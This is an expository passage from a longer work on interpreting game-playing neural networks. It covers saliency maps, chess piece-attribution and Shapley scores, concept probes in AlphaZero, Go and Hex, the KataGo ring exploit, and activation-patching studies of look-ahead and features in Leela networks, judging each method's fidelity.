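Most people who ask about a chess move want to know which parts of the position mattered, not read a full justification, which would be far too long. An answer such as "the move works because of the knight on a4" is a short claim about one decision, and it seems easy to test by taking the knight off the board and running the engine again.

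Two families of methods address this more modest question. Input attribution alters a position piece by piece, or a screen image patch by patch, and scores each part by how much the output changes. Concept probes look for more abstract features, such as king safety, in the network's internal activity. A person can put the results of either method into a sentence, but researchers have written such sentences much more often than they have checked their fidelity.

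### Blurring a patch, removing a piece

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied networks that play Atari video games from the screen image. They blur a small patch of one frame, give the altered frame to the network and measure how far its output moves:

S = ½ · ‖π − π′‖²

Here π is the list of the network's scores for the available actions on the original frame, and π′ is the same list for the blurred frame. The bars mean squaring the difference for each action and adding up the squares. A second formula does the same with the network's value estimate. Repeating this across the screen produces a saliency map, which is brightest where blurring changes the output most. The method uses a blur instead of a grey patch because a patch would add a new shape to the image, whereas a blur mostly makes the ball's position less certain.

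The researchers' Pong program beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. When they watched it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the maps suggested that while the program was lining up the shot, its output depended on very little besides its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. Since the ball and the opponent move in a fully predictable way, the researchers concluded that the program had learned a precise routine that works against this one opponent. If they are right, the explanation that it lures the opponent out of position is plausible but has no fidelity to how the program chooses its moves.

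A map like this can mark features that matter in the position but aren't reasons for the move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess example in which Stockfish plays a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it changes the value of the position enormously. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it changes the policy by making a different bishop move attractive.

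Their own score tries to exclude both. It first converts the values of all the moves into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all moves)

It then combines two quantities:

- Δp is the chosen move's share before the piece disappears, minus its share afterwards. If removing a piece lowers every move equally, Δp is zero. They call this specificity.
- K = 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the removal rearranges the shares of the other moves among themselves. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) They call this relevance.

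The score for the piece is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 4 and there are 30 other legal moves, each worth 0. Removing three different pieces might give these results:

| Piece removed | Effect on the values | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | every move loses 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | only the chosen move loses 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
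| Pawn | one other move rises to 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The chosen move loses 2 points in both the queen and knight cases, and the formula separates the two pieces completely. It does less well with the pawn, whose score falls only from 0.58 to 0.34 after the correction for relevance. The results also depend on the units of Q. Measuring values in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns makes the exponentials far more extreme and changes the map for the same position.

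Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each player tried fifteen puzzles, some without a map and some with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| Specific-and-relevant score | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Fall in the chosen move's own value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

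The paper's text describes the last method as marginally better than no map, but in its table players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it as with no map, so a poor map seems to be worse than none. The improvement with the new score is useful to a student, but it isn't evidence of fidelity, because a map computed from the winning move hints at the solution.

A second test compared the maps with human judgment. Three experts, all rated above 2200, marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. The maps scored a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This measures plausibility rather than fidelity. The two are probably close in a puzzle with only one winning move, since a strong engine and a strong player should find the same tactic. They can easily differ for a quiet move like castling.

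The method also can't mark an empty square, although an open file is often the main reason for a rook move. It removes only one piece at a time, so if two knights guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, and both will look irrelevant.

### Sharing the evaluation among the pieces

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with the two knights by considering every combination of pieces. The method starts with only the kings on the board, adds the other pieces one by one, and records how much each one changes the evaluation. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each piece. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies this to Stockfish's evaluation after converting it into White's chance of winning, which counts as 0.5 when only the two kings are left.

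One of his examples includes the evaluations needed to work through a case with two pieces, a white rook and a black queen:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Rook | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Rook and queen | 0.277 |

If the rook is added first, it raises the evaluation by 0.483, and the queen then lowers it by 0.706. If the queen is added first, it lowers the evaluation by 0.483, and the rook then raises it by 0.260. The rook's Shapley value is the average of 0.483 and 0.260, or about 0.37, and the queen's is about −0.59. Together they account for the whole change from 0.5 to 0.277. This is the method's main attraction, since no other piece-by-piece score described here adds up to the evaluation it is supposed to explain.

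But taking the rook off this board would lower White's evaluation by 0.26, not 0.37. The larger number comes from giving equal weight to a board without the queen, where the rook wins easily. Spinnato himself warns that the values capture relevance across hypothetical positions rather than causal influence in the actual one. The averaging can still be useful. In one of his positions, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because White could give checkmate in several of the reduced positions if the pawn weren't in the way.

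The number of combinations doubles with every piece, so the practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, for which the calculation takes around five minutes on a laptop. The kings get no score because an engine can't evaluate a board without them. In a well-known game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet step with the king, and the method gives the king no credit for it.

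The method also explains an evaluation rather than a choice. White's queen may be worth 0.5 whichever move White plays. A contrastive version could divide up the difference in value between two moves, but one of the moves would be illegal or pointless in many of the reduced positions.

### Deleting a piece makes a different position

In the earlier example, the engine castled instead of capturing the pawn on e5, and a possible reason was that Black's queen could go to d4 and win the pawn back. Testing that reason by deletion means removing Black's queen. Capturing the pawn is then safe, but White is also a queen ahead and nearly every move wins, so the engine's new choice is weak evidence of why it castled.

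Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it changes more than the experimenter intended. A more precise intervention would move White's pawn from c2 to c3, where it guards d4, so the queen can't safely make its double attack. The material stays the same, but the pawn also takes c3 away from White's other knight. If the engine still castles, the double attack may still have been its original reason, because Black can also try to regain the pawn by moving the queen to g5, where it attacks both the knight and the pawn on g2.

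Deleting pieces automatically, without this kind of care, makes some of the boards in the Shapley calculation illegal, for example because the side to move is already giving check. In those cases Spinnato gives the move to the other side, and if the board is still illegal, he records the position as 0.5. Blurring also creates inputs that never occur in play. Pong never shows a smeared ball, so the network hasn't been trained to respond to one. A large change in output may therefore reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the deleted or blurred part.

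### Do the stories survive a change of scene?

People who see that a network's output depends on a region usually go on to say what the program is doing there. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about how game-playing programs behave. In 40 cases, the researchers used the saliency map to suggest what the program had learned. They backed up only three of the claims with further experiments. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a program noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

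So they tested three such stories themselves, in versions of Atari games that let them rearrange the objects. The rearranged screens stay realistic because the game draws them in the normal way.

The first story concerns Breakout, in which a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks bricks out of a wall. Strong programs often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, then send the ball through it to bounce around behind the bricks. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, but this brightness depends heavily on where the tunnel is. If it showed that the program aims at tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere should be bright too. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall or shifted it sideways, however, the pattern didn't move with the tunnel. They reached the same conclusion when they also moved the ball and paddle.

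In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. In separate tests, researchers reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, and made it count down. The program earned less under these changes, usually because it died earlier, so the display affected its play. But the map looked much the same whether the loss of reward was small or large, and changes in the map correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map therefore gave almost no information about how the program used the score.

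Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. These results do not support the last explanation, which seemed obvious from watching, that enemies near the player are brighter because the program has learned to avoid them.

These three hypotheses concerned two games, and the programs were not the ones Greydanus and colleagues had studied. The Pong explanation may well be true. One could test it by changing the ball's path while the program lines up its shot and seeing whether the paddle adjusts. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses, and that seems right for chess too. A map that highlights the knight on a4 gives a good reason to test a few carefully altered positions, but it can't replace those tests.

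### Looking for king safety inside a network

Chess teachers usually explain a quiet move in terms of king safety or mobility, which are properties of the whole arrangement rather than of individual pieces. Researchers can look for these concepts inside a network with a concept probe. They collect many positions, calculate the concept's value and record the network's internal activity for each, and train a very simple model to predict the value from the activity.

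McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this at DeepMind and Google with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in a database of human chess. For most concepts they trained on 100,000 positions and tested on another 30,000. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 numbers each. For every concept and every layer, at many stages of training, they fitted the equation

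predicted concept = w · z + b

where z holds the layer's 16,384 numbers, w holds a weight for each, and b is a constant. They chose the weights to minimize

average squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of w and b)

The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so each prediction relies on a small part of the layer. The probe is deliberately weak because a powerful one could compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then show nothing about AlphaZero.

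The concepts included the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety, and its total score. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as pins, forks and contested files. For numerical concepts, they reported r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. An r² of 0.75 means the squared errors are a quarter of those from guessing the average. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

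| Concept | How well the probes recovered it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 from about the tenth layer, in networks with 64,000 or more training steps |
| The opponent threatens checkmate | accuracy rises throughout the layers |
| Threats in general; difference in piece counts | best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | poor even at its best |

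Most of these concepts appeared early in the full training run, which lasted a million steps. The probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for the first 16,000 steps, and their accuracy on it levelled off at about step 128,000. Their accuracy on many other concepts began to improve at around step 32,000. A second training run gave similar results.

Pawn concepts made up a disproportionate share of the probe's failures. This may be a weakness of the probe rather than of AlphaZero, because there are more pawns than other pieces, and a probe with only a few nonzero weights can't cover them all. A probe's success can also be uninformative. For example, a probe can count each side's pieces almost perfectly from the raw board, so finding that count inside the network shows nothing about what AlphaZero learned.

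McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of concepts. Material carried weight in the prediction from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did from 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. Kramnik, who hadn't seen these results, studied sample games between versions of the program from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. His agreement makes the timeline more believable. But the fitted formula only approximates the network's output, and king safety could have weight in it because it correlates with whatever the network does calculate.

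Among the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's total score, 12 were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to take this into account because Stockfish's search plays out the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does, at least in part. So the probe had found something very similar to Stockfish's score, but with an important difference in the middle of an exchange.

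### Words from Go comments and tests in Hex

Those concepts all had formulas, but many of the words that teachers use don't. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tried to probe for such words directly. They collected 9,524 full-sized Go games in which volunteers had commented on the moves for learners. They then trained probes to predict, from a network's activity on a position, whether the human comment contained a particular Go term. They probed one network trained to imitate human games and another, ELF OpenGo, trained mainly by self-play, like AlphaGo's successors.

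As in the test with the chess experts, the measure is the chance that a position whose comment contains the word scores higher than one whose comment doesn't.

| Word | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (attack on an approach to a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (threat to capture next move) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
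| Force | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were much easier to predict than ordinary words. They were easiest to predict from the network's later layers, while patterns that a short program can detect on the board, such as walls, were easiest to predict from the early layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract patterns, which the network builds up gradually.

These scores depend on the commentators as well as the networks. Experts often don't mention an atari because both players can see it, which lowers the score for the word. The easiest terms belong mostly to the opening, so a probe could do quite well just by detecting that there are few stones on the board. The word "opponents", which the team included as an ordinary word for comparison, scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as high as "joseki". A high score therefore doesn't show that the networks use a concept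 to choose moves.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues at Brown University, probed an AlphaZero-style Hex program for nine concepts and also tested its behaviour in positions it could win only by using them. In Hex, two players fill cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. One of the concepts is the bridge, which beginners soon learn. In a bridge, two of a player's stones have two empty cells between them that both stones touch. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. In the test for this concept, the opponent takes one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it takes the other.

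By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, where a move is wasted because the result is the same whoever fills them. It still played in a dead cell in about 25% of the tests. Dead cells were also harder to detect with the probes. Training may have given the program no incentive to learn about them, since it rewarded only wins and so didn't penalize a wasted move in a won game.

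Results on the behavioural tests began to improve earlier in training than results from the probes. The search found the right replies first, and the network came to represent the concept later, as it was trained to imitate the search. So for part of training, "it completed the bridge because its network recognized one" would have been the wrong explanation of a correct move.

Lovering and colleagues point out that one simpler idea, blocking a chain that is about to win, could explain success on all the connecting concepts. They also didn't check whether the program misplays the positions where the probe fails to detect the bridge. Their two kinds of evidence are consistent with each other, but don't establish that what the probe detects causes the move.

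### Why a readable concept may play no part

If a network records where the bishops stand, a probe can detect whether White still has both, even if nothing in the later layers depends on the bishop pair. The probe could also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Exposed kings and open files tend to occur together, so a probe for king safety may partly detect open files. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal this if the two also occur together there.

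An intervention could separate them, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes many other concepts. One could instead leave the board as it is and alter the internal numbers that the probe reads. If raising the "king in danger" reading makes the network prefer defensive moves, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't, this is good evidence that the network uses something close to king safety. If the change has no effect, the network may not use the concept, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A large change can also push the activity into a state that no real position produces, in which case the output reveals little about how the network normally chooses moves. Experiments of this kind have gone furthest in tracing how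 a network looks ahead.

A probe can show that king safety can be read from layer ten, but it takes an experiment to show that the engine chose its move because of king safety. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so they will miss any that are new to people.

### Shuffling the pieces

Evidence for a concept that comes from ordinary chess games may hold only for those games. Chess960 provides a simple test because it keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. Opening knowledge is then no use, but concepts such as the open file still apply.

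Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, published in 2025, probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. At Chess960 its strength falls to nearer that of an amateur. They trained three kinds of probe on standard positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions. These are the results for the most accurate kind:

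| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper describes the overall result as a 10 to 20% fall in accuracy across all methods, which overstates its own figures. Across the three kinds of probe and six concepts, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of about 7.6. Only four of the 18 falls reached ten points. As proportions of the original accuracy, the falls range from 2% to 15%.

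Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than abstract understanding. The collapse in its playing strength supports this conclusion, but the probes are weaker evidence. A probe trained on standard chess may have learned to rely on clues that are rare in Chess960, so it could fail there even if the network's own concept is intact. New probes trained only on Chess960 positions had accuracies between about 56% and 76%. The concepts may be hard to find in such positions, or 40 examples of each may be too few to learn from.

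They also found that accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the later layers as alien. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for threats in AlphaZero and suggested a less dramatic explanation, that the network uses this information for further calculations and then discards it or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. In Go, the human terms were clearest in the later layers, and in Hex, where a concept was clearest depended on whether it could win the game at once. These studies don't support a general rule about where human concepts are in a network.

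### The ring that Go programs misjudge

Superhuman Go programs provide the clearest case of a concept failing outside familiar positions, and it was found without a probe. The concept is the safety of a group of stones, which survives if the opponent can't fill all the empty points next to it. Judging which groups are safe is one of the first skills a player learns. The programs seemed to have mastered it, since they attacked weak groups, defended their own and beat the best professionals. A commentator who wrote "it defended because the group was in danger" had good reason to believe this.

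In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo searching at superhuman strength, though it isn't good at Go in general. It lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Other strong Go programs shared the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

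The commentator's sentence can still be true of ordinary positions. KataGo's network computes something that agrees with "this group is in danger" almost everywhere in normal play, but not when the group closes into a loop. Such large rings are rare, so a probe trained and tested on normal games could have detected the concept very accurately without revealing the problem. Someone who believed the explanation would have wrongly expected KataGo to save the ring.

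The cause remains uncertain. One possible cause is the type of network, which combines each point with its neighbours layer by layer and so might count the same empty points repeatedly around a loop. Later work on defences counts against this explanation.

KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In 2024, a team that included Wang, Pelrine and Gleave tested this defence and two others. One alternated many times between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The other replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, even against the transformer. As of that study, a Go program could learn to handle the rings it had seen, but nobody had shown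 how to make it judge rings correctly in general.

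## Can a network's look-ahead be traced from the inside?

Altering the board can show which features a move depends on, but not how the network uses them to choose it. To find that out, researchers change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but the network can also play by itself, choosing the move its policy gives the highest probability. A bot that plays this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

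A network playing without a search tree has no principal variation to explain its move. Suppose it gives up a knight, and the sacrifice works only because a rook can then give checkmate. The network may have found the mate, or it may have learned that knights often do well on such squares. "It gave up the knight because the rook mates next" is good chess commentary in both cases, but it is faithful to the network's decision only if information about the rook's move affected the choice.

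### Copying numbers from one position into another

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such information with a technique called activation patching. Leela's network suits it because it is a transformer that processes the 64 squares separately. In each of its 15 layers it holds a list of 768 numbers for every square, and it scores a move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Patching works like this:

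1. Run the network on a position and record the probability it gives to the best move.
2. Change one small detail of the board so that this move is no longer good, run the network again, and save its internal numbers.
3. Run the original position once more, but in one layer replace the list for one square with the saved list from the altered board. The later layers then carry on as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the best move have fallen.

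The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and a fall of 1.88 takes it to 13%. If replacing a list causes a large fall in the move's log odds, the list held information needed for the choice. With 15 layers and 64 squares, there are 960 lists to try in every position.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a rook then gives mate on h4. The altered board differs only on h6, which is on the file along which the rook gives mate. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because that is where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, although the rook won't move there until White's second move. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, where the network reads off the knight's move.

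Replacing one list is a much smaller change than removing a queen from the board, but the resulting mixture of two positions may still be unlike anything a real board produces. The effect on h4 therefore means little unless it is compared with the effects on other squares.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network could hardly solve by recognizing a familiar pattern. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a far smaller network as a filter, with 390,000 adjustable numbers to Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle for any of these reasons:

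- The small network gave more than 10% to any of the solver's moves, which suggested that the puzzle was too easy.
- Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves. A network that misses the solution has no particular reason to represent it.
- The small network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, which meant the line wasn't forced enough.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The small network also helped choose the altered boards. A program generated a few hundred candidates for a typical position by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move below 10%, then picked the one that changed the small network's preferences least. The patches therefore target what Leela's network detects and the weaker one misses.

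Across all these puzzles, patching the landing square of the solver's second move (the third ply) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle reduced them by an average of 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to only 37%.

They then investigated how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much every square draws from every other, and the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. One head in the twelfth layer, which they call L12H12, mattered much more than the rest. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight linked the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Setting this one weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over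 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

Other heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece that makes the second move from carrying information away from that piece's landing square. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it got there.

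Finally, they trained a concept probe to predict the second move's landing square from the network's activity and the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching experiments also showed that disturbing the same square changes the network's choice, which a probe can't show. The explanation "It gave up the knight because the rook mates next" is therefore far better supported than most statements about a network's reasons.

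### What the experiment leaves out

The filter makes look-ahead easier to find, so the results can't show how often the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The results give no evidence, for example, that it looks ahead when it castles in a quiet opening.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture a piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%. In those puzzles, the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 weights combined, so the head may be doing something else.

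Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. They also don't explain exactly how the network calculates the line. They studied a single line of play, but a player who asks "why this move rather than that one?" wants to know whether the network compared two lines.

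### Longer lines and a second option

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both longer lines and alternatives in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the first three plies all land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 is also more active in lines that end in mate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines that don't. "The network looked ahead" can therefore refer to several mechanisms, and a reader who understands one of them can't assume that it operates in the next position.

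Patching the landing square of the fifth ply had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. Cruz says the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the solver's fourth. At that distance, patching had little effect, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz also found that probes could locate the opponent's replies quite accurately, even though patching those replies had no strong direct effect.

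To study alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and clearly favors one continuation after each. The solver's four moves had to land on different squares, and the solution couldn't be a checkmate. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified. In these, patching the landing square of the second move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. So the network seems to play one move partly because of what would follow the other, which a contrastive explanation would have to mention. The effects were small, however, and some groups had as few as 36 puzzles.

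Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The answer affects which verb an explanation should use. "The mate on h4 made the network prefer the knight move" is supported in either case, but "It calculated that Black must take the knight" describes a step-by-step process that nobody has traced.

### Splitting a whole network into features

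Patching a square shows where important information is, but not what that information is. A list of 768 numbers can hold many facts about the position at once, and a single number usually helps encode several of them. Researchers call this superposition. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to separate these facts throughout a newer Leela network called BT4.

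Each of its 15 layers contains an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the numbers on each square. Lin and colleagues trained a replacement layer to imitate every one of these 30 modules. For an MLP, the imitation is

output ≈ W · z + b

where z has 16,384 entries, one for each "feature", and all but the 30 largest are set to zero. W holds a fixed pattern of numbers for each feature, and b is a constant. The limit of 30 per square forces the replacement layer to describe what it sees with a few specialized features instead of a blend of everything. The replacement for an attention module follows the same principle, and also records which other squares contributed to a feature.

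People can then look at the boards on which a feature is most active and guess its meaning. Three chess players rated how consistent these boards looked, from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the MLP features 4.15, the attention features 3.73, and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

To test what a feature does, the researchers steer it, by changing its contribution in the running network:

h′ = h + α · a · w

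Here h is the list of numbers for a square, a is how active the feature is, w is the feature's pattern, and α is the strength of the steering. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −2 subtracts that contribution twice, which reverses its sign.

A "reasoning pathway" for one candidate move takes many such tests:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how much the probability of the move changes.
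2. Keep the features with the largest effects. In their main example there are 200.
3. For each pair, remove the feature in the earlier layer and measure how much the later one weakens or strengthens.
4. Draw a link wherever the change is more than 10%.
5. Group features with related meanings, so that a person can read the diagram.

Different moves have largely separate pathways. In a random position, the top 100 features for each of the two most probable moves have about 13 in common, or 7.05% of the distinct features in both lists. They have about 3 in common when the network strongly prefers one move, and about 24 when both moves start from the same square. Answering a contrastive question (why this move rather than that one) therefore involves comparing two long lists with little in common, rather than identifying a single deciding feature.

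### A mate in one that the network nearly misses

BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where it misses the mate. White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7 with checkmate (Qxh7). The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't take the queen because a black knight on g7 is in the way. The network gives Qxh7 only 28.8%, while it gives 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn (fxg7) and 26.1% to another queen move, Qxd7.

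They changed several things and watched the probability of the mate:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three attention features from carrying information about the bishop from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Steer the same three features with α = −2 | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "a black rook guards this square" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
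| Leave the pawn, but remove the network's "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |

The results for the bishop and the rook fit what a chess teacher would say about the mate, but those for the pawn are more surprising because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues propose that the network overrates the pawn's defense of the queen on h3, and so treats White's position as stable and prefers a cautious continuation. They call this "defensive fixation".

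The claim that the pawn matters is very well supported, because a single feature moves the probability by 62 percentage points. The evidence for how the pawn affects the choice is weaker. Removing the pawn feature reduced a "queen exchange" feature on h3 by 37%, which Lin and colleagues read as the network now treating the queen as unprotected. But when they steered the queen-exchange feature directly, with α = −2, the probability of the mate rose by no more than 3.6 points. In a second proposed step, the threat of a rook check moves from g2 to g7 once the pawn feature is gone. Copying that threat to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of fxg7 only from 35.8% to 32.6%. The proposed steps between the pawn and the choice account for very little of the pawn's effect, at least when tested one at a time.

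Deleting the pawn on g2 leaves the queen on h3 without its protector, so a move that leaves the queen there may be worse for ordinary chess reasons. Removing the network's pawn feature has much the same effect. Both tests show what the network would prefer without the pawn, but they don't show that it gives the pawn too much weight when the pawn is there. "The network hesitated because of the pawn on g2" is a fair short explanation of this failure, but "because it suffers from defensive fixation" is a hypothesis.

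### How well a label fits a feature

Every description of a pathway depends on the names people have given its features. Lin and colleagues tested some of these names by turning each into a rule that a program can check on the board. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
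|---|---|---|
| Own pawn here | 100% | 100% |
| Own bishop can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The predicted move lands here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A rook or queen threatens to give check here | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| An enemy rook guards this square along the rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The predicted move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |

An explanation can use the label "own pawn" unchanged. The rook label is almost always right when its feature is active, but the feature stays inactive on about three quarters of the squares that fit the description. Lin and colleagues think this often happens because the network splits a concept more finely than the label does. The feature may respond only to certain kinds of rook defence, while other features respond to the rest. A reader told that the network "checks whether a rook guards the square" will expect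 this feature to be active on about four times as many of those squares as it is.

Low recall also makes it risky to draw conclusions from a feature's absence. In the mating position, the rook feature is inactive on h7, and Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rook doesn't guard the pawn. But the feature's recall is 23.8%, so it would often be inactive even if the rook did guard the pawn. The copying experiment is better evidence because it shows that the feature, when present, suppresses the mate.

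Low precision is a different fault, because it means the label is sometimes false. It is partly due to the test, which counts a feature as active once it exceeds 10% of its maximum, so faint background activity counts as a mistake. The queen-exchange feature in the table is from layer 5, whereas the one in the story about the g2 pawn is from layer 10 and is not listed among the tested features.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess network designed partly to make such labels easier to find. Like the Leela networks, it keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so a person can see on which squares, as well as in which positions, a feature is active. Some features look meaningless across a set of boards until the active square is marked. Monroe and colleagues found many features that correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

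The researchers studied MAIA-3, which predicts human players' moves rather than the best moves. Their replacement layers cover the MLPs in only two of its eight layers, chosen partly because those two had looked the most interpretable in earlier checks, so the proportion of readable features may be lower in the other six. They call the results preliminary and don't report steering any features, so it remains untested whether detecting a pin led MAIA-3 to the move it predicted.

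Their analysis of attention gives another reason to be careful with labels. In one head of a related network, the weights that depend on board geometry cover many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king moves late in the game. A name like "king-movement head" would be accurate only in endgames.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

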